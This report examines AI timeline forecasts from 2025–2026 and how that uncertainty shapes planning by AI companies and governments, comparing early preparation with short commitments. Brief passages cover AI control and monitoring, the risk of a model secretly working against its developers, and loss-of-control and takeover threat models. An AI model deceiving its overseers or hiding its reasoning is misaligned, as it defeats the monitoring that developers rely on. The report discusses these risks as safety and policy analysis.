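# How uncertainty about AI timelines affects long-term planning by AI companies and governments

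## What is known about when advanced AI will arrive, and why plans depend on it

AI companies and governments must choose many measures years before they take effect. A company that wants a larger data centre must first secure land, electricity and chips. A legislature must draft a law, pass it and set up the body that will enforce it. Research on AI safety needs specialists, who take years to train. The value of these measures depends on what AI can do by the time they are in place, which nobody can predict with confidence. Informed estimates of when AI will outperform human experts at almost everything range from as early as 2027 to the second half of the century. Some planners therefore prepare for an early date. Others keep their commitments short until the evidence improves, or begin with limited steps and state in advance what evidence would change them. All of these approaches rely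 on forecasts, so it matters how reliable the forecasts are.

### Forecasts as spreads of probability

An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or effect. People usually quote a single year, but a full timeline is a probability distribution that gives the chance of the event happening in each future year. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The 80% interval runs from the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance it will have happened to the year by which that chance reaches 90%.

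Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* and a leading figure among those who expect advanced AI early, has published probability distributions for when it will arrive. The philosopher Toby Ord reproduced one in his 2026 essay for Forethought, *Broad Timelines*. It forecasts the arrival of AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks", with a mode of 2028, a median of 2030, and an 80% interval from 2027 to some year after 2050. The mode is earlier than the median because the distribution has a long right tail, since the event cannot happen in the past but may be decades away. Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by the end of 2028. An official who heard only the median would not know that the same forecast puts 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on everything later.

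Ord's own distribution is for the arrival of *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes civilisation. Ord's rough test is whether the AI could take over the world if its goals were misaligned with human ones, and whether it is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The median is 2038, and the 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. Ord and Kokotajlo would be in different camps in most debates about timelines, but each takes seriously both an arrival within a few years and one after 2050.

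Surveys of larger groups give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry figures, policy researchers and "superforecasters" (people with strong records on short-range questions), who answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more to run than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour.

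The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would be by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the typical expert thinks AGI becomes as likely as not sometime after 2050. The overall figures are rough because medians of separate answers do not combine exactly. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance and, on the same assumption, a 50% chance by 2047.

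The panel also forecast the length of the software tasks that AI models would be able to complete. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures this length as the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened, the best result at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, and the experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. More than four-fifths of the rise that the experts expected over eight months had appeared in eighteen days. This is a reason to treat the late end of the panel's range with some caution, though one fast result does not show that the panel is wrong about 2050.

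### How the forecasts moved in 2026

The best-documented revisions come from the AI Futures Project, the small group behind *AI 2027*. Its forecasters estimate when an "automated coder" will arrive, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and his colleague Eli Lifland's was early 2032. By April 2026, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), their medians had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

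Two judgements account for much of the change in the forecast date. The group had assumed that METR's task length doubled every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now put the figure at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5. After seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the task length an automated coder would need to manage at 80% reliability from three years to one. On a simple exponential with a four-month doubling time, lowering this requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

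In August the group added other methods. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred one based on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers (another used company revenue). If uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate, the wait is

months = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)].

Kokotajlo's middle estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20, which together give 21 months, or about May 2028. Kokotajlo also named 1.04 as something like a lower bound for present uplift. Changing only the present uplift to 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030. Changing only the doubling time, to the roughly 3.5 months implied by surveys of Anthropic's staff, moves it to late 2027. Disagreement about present conditions alone can therefore shift the date by two and a half years.

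The three methods gave similar dates, the group's timelines grew slightly shorter, and its members wrote that they felt somewhat more confident. They clarified that their dates assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible. A delay caused by a government would not prove such a forecast wrong.

Less than three months later they had to revise again. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data, staff surveys and about fifteen interviews, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed some 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research. The estimate of the pace is uncertain. It ranges from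 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why merely doubling the pace of AI progress could matter so much. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and the quality of the methods. If computing power grows no faster than before and overall progress doubles, the methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving them takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two count equally, progress varies with the square root of labour, so labour must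 have sped up by about four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the higher pace, which raises the figure to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve. If the process compounds, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) follows within a year. Cotra calls that extrapolation naive, and each step in it rests on a round-number assumption.

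The report was the AI Futures Project's largest single reason for changing its dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, all the authors expected a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company would then rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations ranged from July 2027 to mid-2028. In February, the same group had reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario.

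Advances in mathematics pushed in the same direction. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem (Häggström 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that proof-checking programs accepted every step (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Forecasts on the site Metaculus had put a solution in the 2040s as recently as July, and at about 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, cautions that many users leave old forecasts standing, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035,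 though nowhere near 2026.

Commentators disagree about whether AI's progress in mathematics predicts its progress in other fields. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he predicted AI that matches the best human experts in every field by 2030 at the latest, and considered 2027 plausible. Ord had objected that AI proves theorems but shows little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that this hardly matters for AI research, because companies want recipes that measurably improve their models and have little use for theory for its own sake. His reply is strong for the part of AI research that companies can score automatically. It applies less to law, management and medicine, which his forecast also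 covers, because good work in those fields is harder to recognise.

Others' forecasts moved less. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows development. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, has long argued for later dates. He debated Kokotajlo in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (27 November 2026). Erdil saw about a 20% chance that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo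 put it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. His earlier median of 2045 was for the full automation of remote work.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the distributions in Ord's essay and the AI Futures Project's first three sets of dates all predate October's results in mathematics. The November forecasts came after those results, but only the Erdil–Kokotajlo debate appeared after the Riemann proof. The newer figures therefore come from individuals and one small team. Several of these forecasters revised their views in response to the same METR report, so their revisions are not independent pieces of evidence.

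### Why the spread persists

Some of the disagreement arises because people often use the same words for different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and its human authors checked, separates three of these events. First, a system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Later, businesses and the public use it widely. Later still, productivity, employment or the balance of power between states measurably changes. Computer scientists tend to forecast the first event and economists the last, so a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

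AI may become capable of doing work long before it has a large effect on the economy. Factories in the United States took two to four decades to turn electrification into higher productivity across whole sectors. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, so electrification is a weak guide to how long AI will take. Forecasts also depend on which event is being predicted. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers discussed by Sarma and colleagues, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

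| Forecast | Made in | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, in Sarma and colleagues | 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, in Sarma and colleagues | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Metaculus, in Sarma and colleagues | Early 2026 | AGI by the site's own, lower bar | About 2033 |
| Ord, in Forethought | 2026, before autumn | Transformative AI | 2038 |
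| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, with no deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

Better definitions would narrow this range but not eliminate it. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. In one tournament, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion. One reason for such disagreement is that nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI. A weather forecaster who often gives a 70% chance of rain can check whether it rains on about 70% of those days, but AGI forecasts can't yet be checked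 this way. A good record on questions that resolve within months may not carry over to an unprecedented event. One analysis of a limited set of past predictions found that forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they made the prediction.

Tests of AI progress also become less useful over time. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and leading benchmarks often *saturate* within two years of release, meaning the best models score near the maximum and the test can no longer measure improvement. Some test questions leak into training data, so a high score partly reflects memory. METR's task length was meant to avoid a ceiling, but the AI Futures Project came to rely on it less because nobody knows what length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does.

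### Deep uncertainty and the timing of plans

Decision theorists distinguish risk, where the outcome is unknown but the probabilities are agreed, from *deep uncertainty*, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that should produce them. An insurer faces risk because it cannot tell which houses will burn this year but has a good idea how many. AI timelines are a case of deep uncertainty. A planner could average several experts' distributions, and Ord suggests that blending those Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave in 2023 would be a reasonable choice. But there is no record of past success from which to set the weights. There is also reason to doubt individual models. The most aggressive distribution in the August model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report in November. They sensibly looked for faults in the model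 but could not settle on an explanation.

How much timelines matter to a plan depends on its *lead time*, the time between deciding on a measure and having it work. The chance that a measure comes too late is the probability that advanced AI arrives before the measure takes effect. A safeguard that will be ready in January 2029, but must be in place before AI surpasses every human expert through an intelligence explosion, has about a 20% chance of being too late on Erdil's November view and more than 50% on Kokotajlo's. Longer projects are at risk even if timelines are moderate. Ord recalls that Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance about ten years ago; it now has hundreds of practitioners. On Ord's own distribution, an effort that needed another ten years would have only slightly better than an even chance of maturing before transformative AI.

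*Warning time* is the time between the first usable sign of a development and the moment a response must be in place. Planners can wait for the sign only if warning time is longer than lead time; otherwise, they have to start work before it appears. A sign is usable only once planners know of it, and outsiders often learn of a capability well after the company that built it. For example, Anthropic deployed the Mythos preview internally on 24 February 2026 and released it on 7 April, according to the AI Futures Project. METR published its measurement on 8 May, ten weeks after the internal deployment. The model nearly fulfilled the expert panel's year-end forecast, but it had already been in use inside the company for eight weeks when the panel began to answer. Governments that rely on annual assessments would lose more time than that. The International AI Safety Report, designed as a yearly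 review, needed two interim updates in 2025 because capabilities advanced faster than its schedule.

A planner who cannot count on enough warning has to make a *commitment*, a promise, contract or rule that is hard to reverse, while the evidence is still poor. The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but they know too little about its effects to choose well. By the time the effects are clear, businesses, habits and laws have formed around the technology, and changing course is slow and expensive.

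Nobody knows how long planning for AI can be put off without much harm, and waiting may not make forecasts clearer. When a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow the uncertainty about automated coding, the AI Futures Project replied that on average it should, but that the uncertainty could easily grow instead. If progress is slower than expected and the forecast date moves later, the remaining probability spreads over more years, leaving forecasters less sure of the date than before.

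## The case for planning as if advanced AI will come soon

Another year of evidence may not settle when advanced AI will arrive, but planners can still consider whether preparing too early or too late would do more harm. Preparing for an early arrival makes sense if the chance of one is substantial and being unready would be far worse than being ready too soon, even if a later arrival is more likely.

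Many people who argue for planning as if advanced AI will come soon also expect it to. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI, says in its research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that AI smarter than the smartest humans might arrive "in the 2020s or 2030s", and that governments should start now to build the means to stop its development. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are earlier and more precise, but its policy proposals begin with much the same measures.

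### The argument from unequal costs

Sarma and colleagues present what they call a common argument for preparing early, which compares two errors. In the first, transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments have not prepared. Companies deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards, systems fail where failure does the most harm, and officials improvise rules. In the second, governments prepare during the 2020s and transformative AI does not arrive until 2050. They have paid early for testing facilities, technical staff and monitoring, but most of these are useful anyway.

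The case for planning early depends heavily on whether a government or company could recover from being unprepared. A government that has overspent on preparation can cut the budget the following year. MIRI's agenda treats loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon, and human extinction as its likely consequence, which would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. If a badly handled arrival would instead cause several years of disruption followed by recovery, being unprepared and overspending are much closer in severity. The argument therefore depends on views about how dangerous advanced AI is as well as when it will come.

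Supporters of planning for early AI add that there may be no time to prepare once the danger is obvious. The blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes a world that could go from nearly normal to controlled by a superintelligence within a year or two. Even a competent government would struggle to respond that quickly. Alexander borrows the economist Milton Friedman's point that real political change happens in crises and favours whoever already has a plausible plan.

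A separate argument is that preparation for the early arrival of advanced AI is more neglected. Only people already at work or about to start can help if it arrives in 2028, whereas by 2045 a larger and better-informed generation of specialists will have had two decades to prepare, so one more person starting today adds little. Sarma and colleagues similarly advise planners to concentrate on plausible, consequential scenarios that "lack adequate preparation". Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, thought that in 2025 only a handful of people across all three branches of the US government understood what was happening.

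The description of short timelines as neglected is now dated. By August 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the government to support work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Neglect also makes extra effort more valuable only if that effort can still achieve something. If advanced AI is eighteen months away, preparation may be badly neglected, but there may also be few projects that anyone could finish in time.

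### A break-even rule

The unequal-costs argument has a simple arithmetical form. A programme is worth starting if

probability that it is needed in time × loss it would prevent > cost.

Suppose a hypothetical programme costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 4. It breaks even if the loss has a 25% chance of happening without it. At 28%, the expected benefit is 1.12, which exceeds the cost, but at 20% it is only 0.8. These percentages resemble real forecasts. Kokotajlo gives 28% for the current US presidential term, and Erdil gives about 20% for an intelligence explosion before 2029, though they were forecasting slightly different events. A difference of eight percentage points, which is small in this field, can therefore reverse the decision about whether to fund the programme.

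Other assumptions move the threshold even further:

| Illustrative programme costing 1 unit | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| Prevents a loss of 4 | 25% |
| Prevents a loss of 4, but has only a 50% chance of working | 50% |
| Prevents a loss of 4, but does 1 unit of harm if AI comes late | 40% |
| Prevents a loss of 100 | 1% |

With a loss of 100, Kokotajlo and Erdil would both approve the programme, even if they still disagreed about dates. People who think extinction is at stake usually reason from something like this row, so later forecasts seldom change their minds. The date affects the decision only when the cost is a sizeable fraction of the loss.

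Programmes also take time to set up, and they help only if they are ready before advanced AI arrives. If a forecaster gives a 28% chance that it arrives by January 2029, but 10 of those percentage points fall before a programme would be ready, that leaves an 18% chance that it arrives by that date with the programme in place, which is too low to justify the programme. Very short timelines therefore strengthen the case for quick measures and weaken the case for slow ones.

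In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discussed when the government should begin to "pace" AI, meaning to control how soon companies develop systems above a given level of ability. The team was confident that strict pacing should start at roughly the point when AI can fully automate coding, but its members' median dates for that point ran from 2027 to 2030. Although they broadly agree about the danger, some thought strict pacing would already be clearly good, while others thought it neutral or weakly good. The post attributes this split partly to their different forecasts. All of them supported an immediate trial of milder limits, whatever their forecasts.

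### What governments would do in the next one to three years

Marsh wants governments to begin with the measures that take longest. Congress would set up a small, two-year joint committee on AGI, with its own staff and the power to demand confidential information from AI companies. The executive branch would bring in specialists through secondments and a reserve corps. Federal pay is low by AI industry standards, so Marsh suggests borrowing people whose employers would keep paying most of their salaries.

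Marsh's other priority is to make an agreement with China possible, whether or not anyone wants one yet. The government would keep a register of where each advanced AI chip is and who owns it. It would also fund equipment that lets a data centre run finished models, which is called *inference*, but not train new ones. Inspectors could then verify a halt in training without shutting down the machines that earn AI companies most of their revenue. Fitting the equipment widely would take a few thousand vetted installers and auditors, who would need training first. Delay makes all of this harder, because every year there are more chips to find and China makes more of its own.

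MIRI's agenda calls this kind of preparation an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI development on demand. MIRI's team wants an eventual halt, possibly lasting decades, but argues that even for people who disagree, "it should be uncontroversial that humanity should be able to stop AI development". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sketches one way to use the switch. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation used in any training run, restrict dangerous research, and track chips to check that members comply.

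The most detailed plan is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 that the group describes as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. MIRI's team would stop development for as long as safety requires, whereas the AI Futures Project thinks that people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

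In the account given by Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips and locate the existing ones. The group thinks they could find 98.5% of existing chips. They move these to licensed data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. Companies continue to train models under a capability limit that the two governments raise together, then pause in the mid-2030s, when their systems are about as capable as the best human experts. Those systems then work on the safety problems that must be solved before anyone builds more capable ones.

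Although the scenario ends late, preparation for it has to start early. Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. If a crisis in 2028 persuades two presidents to negotiate, engineers would need to begin by about the end of 2026 to have it ready in time, before either government has asked for it.

The US government could also act alone. The AI Futures Project thinks it could order a pause with almost no preparation, though this would have more drawbacks than a system it had rehearsed. A more refined version would require companies to spend, for example, 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish. Publication makes the rule easier to enforce, because a company that used its safety allowance to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the findings with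 its competitors. For now, the group proposes a trial with a safety share of 5–20%, and agreements that let outside auditors work inside the companies.

### What companies would do, and what they would drop

Safety researchers who plan for advanced AI to arrive within two or three years usually assume that governments will not act in time and that no scientific breakthrough will help. A company then has to rely on improved versions of the tools it already has. At a minimum, by the time its models can replace a top researcher, it must be able to prevent their theft. It must also ensure that the first AI able to greatly speed up safety research is not secretly working against its developers, because the company will depend on that AI's results.

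In the near term, a company with these two aims would avoid new model designs that hide a model's reasoning, even if they were cheaper to run. Today's models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, so the company can read it for signs of deception. The company would also assign a full team to monitoring how its models behave internally, and test *control* methods, which limit the damage a model could do if it were hostile.

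Slower projects would lose priority. Research into the basic workings of neural networks could continue, but the company would not count on its results. Full protection against the best-resourced foreign intelligence services is probably out of reach in two or three years, so security staff would have to choose which parts of it to build. Some researchers might stop running experiments and instead write detailed research proposals for future AI systems to carry out. These choices make sense if advanced AI arrives when the company expects. If it takes fifteen years, the company's best people will have worked on short-term fixes for models that were retired long ago.

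### Whether acting early wastes only money

Sarma and colleagues object that the unequal-costs argument can justify almost any precaution, since anyone can defend one more safety programme by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe. As the last row of the table shows, if the possible loss is large enough, the argument justifies every programme, including those that contradict one another. A supporter can reply that budgets are limited, so programmes have to compete on how much risk each removes for the money spent. The argument can then be used to rank programmes, but not to set the total budget. Ranking also requires evidence that a programme would work, which is scarce for measures that nobody has tried.

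They also dispute the assumption that the main downside of preparing early is wasted money. Premature rules impose compliance costs that start-ups often cannot bear, though large companies can. Obstacles to publishing open models could leave power with a few leading laboratories. Badly drafted restrictions might also block defensive uses of today's AI or discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. These harms belong in the third row of the table, where 1 unit of damage if advanced AI arrives late raises the break-even probability from 25% to 40%.

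One answer is to build regulatory capacity first and impose restrictions later. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid overregulating in the short term while they develop the ability to regulate competently. Examples of such capacity include a chip register, a congressional committee, a trained corps of inspectors and, as long as it is not used, MIRI's Off Switch. Marsh concedes that a government with more expertise might pass bad rules or take control of the AI industry, but considers this a minor risk.

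The answer does not cover the more ambitious proposals. Alexander writes that if AI brings only a few modest innovations in the 2040s, the argument was wrong and none of it matters much. That may be true for an essayist, but a government that had moved nearly all its AI chips into inspected compounds would have made a very expensive mistake. Slowing down can also create dangers. The AI Futures Project warns that unused computing power could accumulate during an international agreement, so that AI would advance extremely fast if the agreement collapsed. It also notes that an unscrupulous government could use rules based on risk assessments to punish a company it disliked.

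Sarma and colleagues accept part of the argument. They think security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being surprised by a dangerous capability is substantially worse than building test facilities too soon. They do not extend this to economic policy or to regulation in general. This distinction is sound. Acting too late is clearly worse than acting too early when governments can easily abandon a measure, but this is much less clear when the measure restricts what people may build.

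### Missed dates and slow work

A plan that depends on an early date can lose support when the date passes. The title *AI 2027* presented a single year to readers who never saw the probability distribution behind it. Critics compare such warnings to crying wolf and worry that officials who have prepared for an emergency once will be less willing to do so again. During 2025, Kokotajlo's estimate moved from about 2027 to about 2030. Sarma and colleagues regard such revisions as healthy because they show that forecasters are responding to evidence.

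The group's defence is that it revises its forecasts in public. When its dates moved earlier again in April 2026, the AI Futures Project gave the announcement the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, so the changes had evidently not stopped senators from inviting him. But new evidence that year mostly favoured short timelines, so the invitation is weak evidence of how senators would react if 2030 passed without superintelligence. If that happened because governments had slowed AI, as *AI 2040* recommends, some people would still conclude that there had never been any danger.

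Planners can avoid naming a year by tying measures to what AI can do, as the pacing proposal does with automated coding. This works less well for preparations with long lead times, because planners still have to guess when to begin.

The remaining objection is that planning for short timelines neglects work that takes five years or more. A funder who in 2016 supported only projects likely to produce results by 2019 would not have supported the effort to found the field of AI governance, which now supplies many of the people whom short-timeline plans rely on. Planners who expect advanced AI to arrive without delay can offer a partial reply, that AI may soon speed up research that now takes years, but they would then have to trust the AI with the research meant to establish whether it can be trusted.

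For MIRI and the AI Futures Project, a halt or a ten-year delay would restore the time that slow research needs. They see preparing for the early arrival of advanced AI mainly as a way to postpone it, and the more likely a delay is, the more worthwhile it is to start long projects. Marsh considered an international slowdown the least likely of the four courses he described, and a race among private companies one of the two most likely.

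## The case for short commitments and waiting for evidence

Preparing early usually means making commitments before anyone knows when advanced AI will arrive. The Trump administration resists this because it wants American companies to stay free to move as fast as their Chinese rivals. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor resist it because they want governments to restrict AI only on good evidence, and to make society better at withstanding harm in the meantime. Both would keep binding commitments few and short, but proof that AI had become dangerous might change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds and not the administration's.

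### The administration's case for speed

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI companies should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed. According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), President Trump responded the next day that the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins". He conceded that guardrails were possible but said "negative forces" were warning of "things that won't happen".

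Vice President JD Vance was more cautious, saying in IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) that he wanted to "regulate smartly" while staying ahead in a "long-term AI race". He also distrusted the companies' requests for regulation, which he said felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", though he did not explain what the companies stood to gain.

Trump took the same position on cooperation with China. On the day of his talks with President Xi Jinping, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Two days later, he ruled out "putting on brakes" and said that a country in the lead does not open its technology to its rival (Al Jazeera, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). On 29 September he met technology executives at the White House to agree on voluntary commitments, which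 Basu summed up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

By November Trump sounded more flexible. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He said China had no such restrictions, although it has regulated public generative AI services since 2023. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

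His tone changed over these weeks, but his test for a rule was still that it must not make the United States lose its lead. An official can apply that test without forecasting when advanced AI will arrive. On this view, a rule that binds American companies for several years is risky because China might speed up during that time and the companies could not respond.

The administration does accept binding rules that protect the lead. Days before the Shenzhen speech, the Commerce Department issued a rule to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. It would require data-centre operators in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, to obtain American licences. The value of such controls depends on when transformative AI arrives. In an essay for Forethought, Ord points out that if it arrives only in 2035, chip controls may have backfired by giving China 13 years and a strong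 incentive to build its own industry. He writes that the White House considered this danger when it drafted the original controls, but was focused on shorter timelines.

Keeping options open is a respectable reason for light regulation while the evidence is unclear, but it would be more convincing if the administration said what evidence it was waiting for. None of these statements names a capability or an accident that would change the policy, and the claim that the predicted dangers "won't happen" is itself a confident forecast.

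### Rules that follow evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI is a powerful general-purpose technology whose benefits and disruptions spread only as fast as people and organisations can adopt it. Before a new capability changes the economy, companies have to build products around it, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. If they are right, governments will often be able to watch a problem develop before they restrict anything.

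The essay also rejects the kind of break-even calculation that supporters of early preparation use. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither records of similar events nor precise models, so their estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. The effect of a policy is also uncertain, and a restriction meant to prevent a catastrophe could make one more likely.

For example, a government that fears superintelligence might allow only a few licensed companies to build the most capable models, so it can watch them closely. But then thousands of applications would depend on the same few models, and a flaw in one model would expose every application built on it. Encouraging open models spreads that risk but makes a dangerous system harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that a compromise between the two approaches would work. They also think a liberal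 state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that a restriction needs an especially strong justification if it responds to anticipated harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or comes from the executive without the usual democratic process. They cite encryption as a cautionary case. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption went on to make online banking and commerce possible. The case shows that governments can badly misjudge a new technology, but also that they can reverse a mistaken restriction, which somewhat weakens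 the argument against trying one.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to gather evidence while they wait. Researchers know surprisingly little about how attackers actually use AI, and the best-known database of AI incidents relies on news reports, which cover an unrepresentative selection of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research on such questions and require more monitoring of how people use AI and how it fails. They would also judge every AI policy partly by whether it makes evidence easier or harder to gather.

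For Kapoor and Narayanan, good evidence of serious harm would strengthen the case for a restriction, whereas Trump and Vance would still want to know whether the restriction let China catch up. The two sides also favor different rules. Kapoor and Narayanan support transparency requirements for AI developers and legal protection for whistleblowers. They regard chip export controls as a modest intervention that does little to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, because openly available models are only months behind the best.

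### What waiting is worth

Economists have a method for valuing the freedom to decide later. A financial option gives its holder the right to buy something at a set price. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explain that a firm able to postpone an irreversible investment holds something similar, called a *real option*. Once the firm invests, it loses the chance to decide with better information, and it should count that loss as part of the investment's cost.

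Suppose that a government is considering a programme that costs 100 and that it cannot undo. The programme will turn out to be worth either 180 or 40, with equal odds, perhaps depending on whether advanced AI arrives early or late. If the government commits now, the average result is

½ × (180 − 100) + ½ × (40 − 100) = 10.

If it first learns which future it is in, it can start the programme in the good case and drop it in the bad one:

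½ × (180 − 100) + ½ × 0 = 40.

Starting the programme today is better than never starting it. But waiting is worth 30 more than starting today, because it avoids a 50% chance of losing 60.

Delay usually has a price. If it destroys a share *d* of the programme's value, waiting is worth

½ × [180 × (1 − d) − 100] = 40 − 90d.

The value of waiting falls to 10, the same as the value of committing now, when *d* is one third. Below that, waiting is better, as long as it brings useful information and the government can still act on what it learns.

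Both assumptions can partly fail. If the evidence never arrives, a government that has already lost a tenth or more of the programme's value would do best to drop the programme, because its average value is now below its cost. Waiting is therefore justified only if the evidence is likely enough to arrive.

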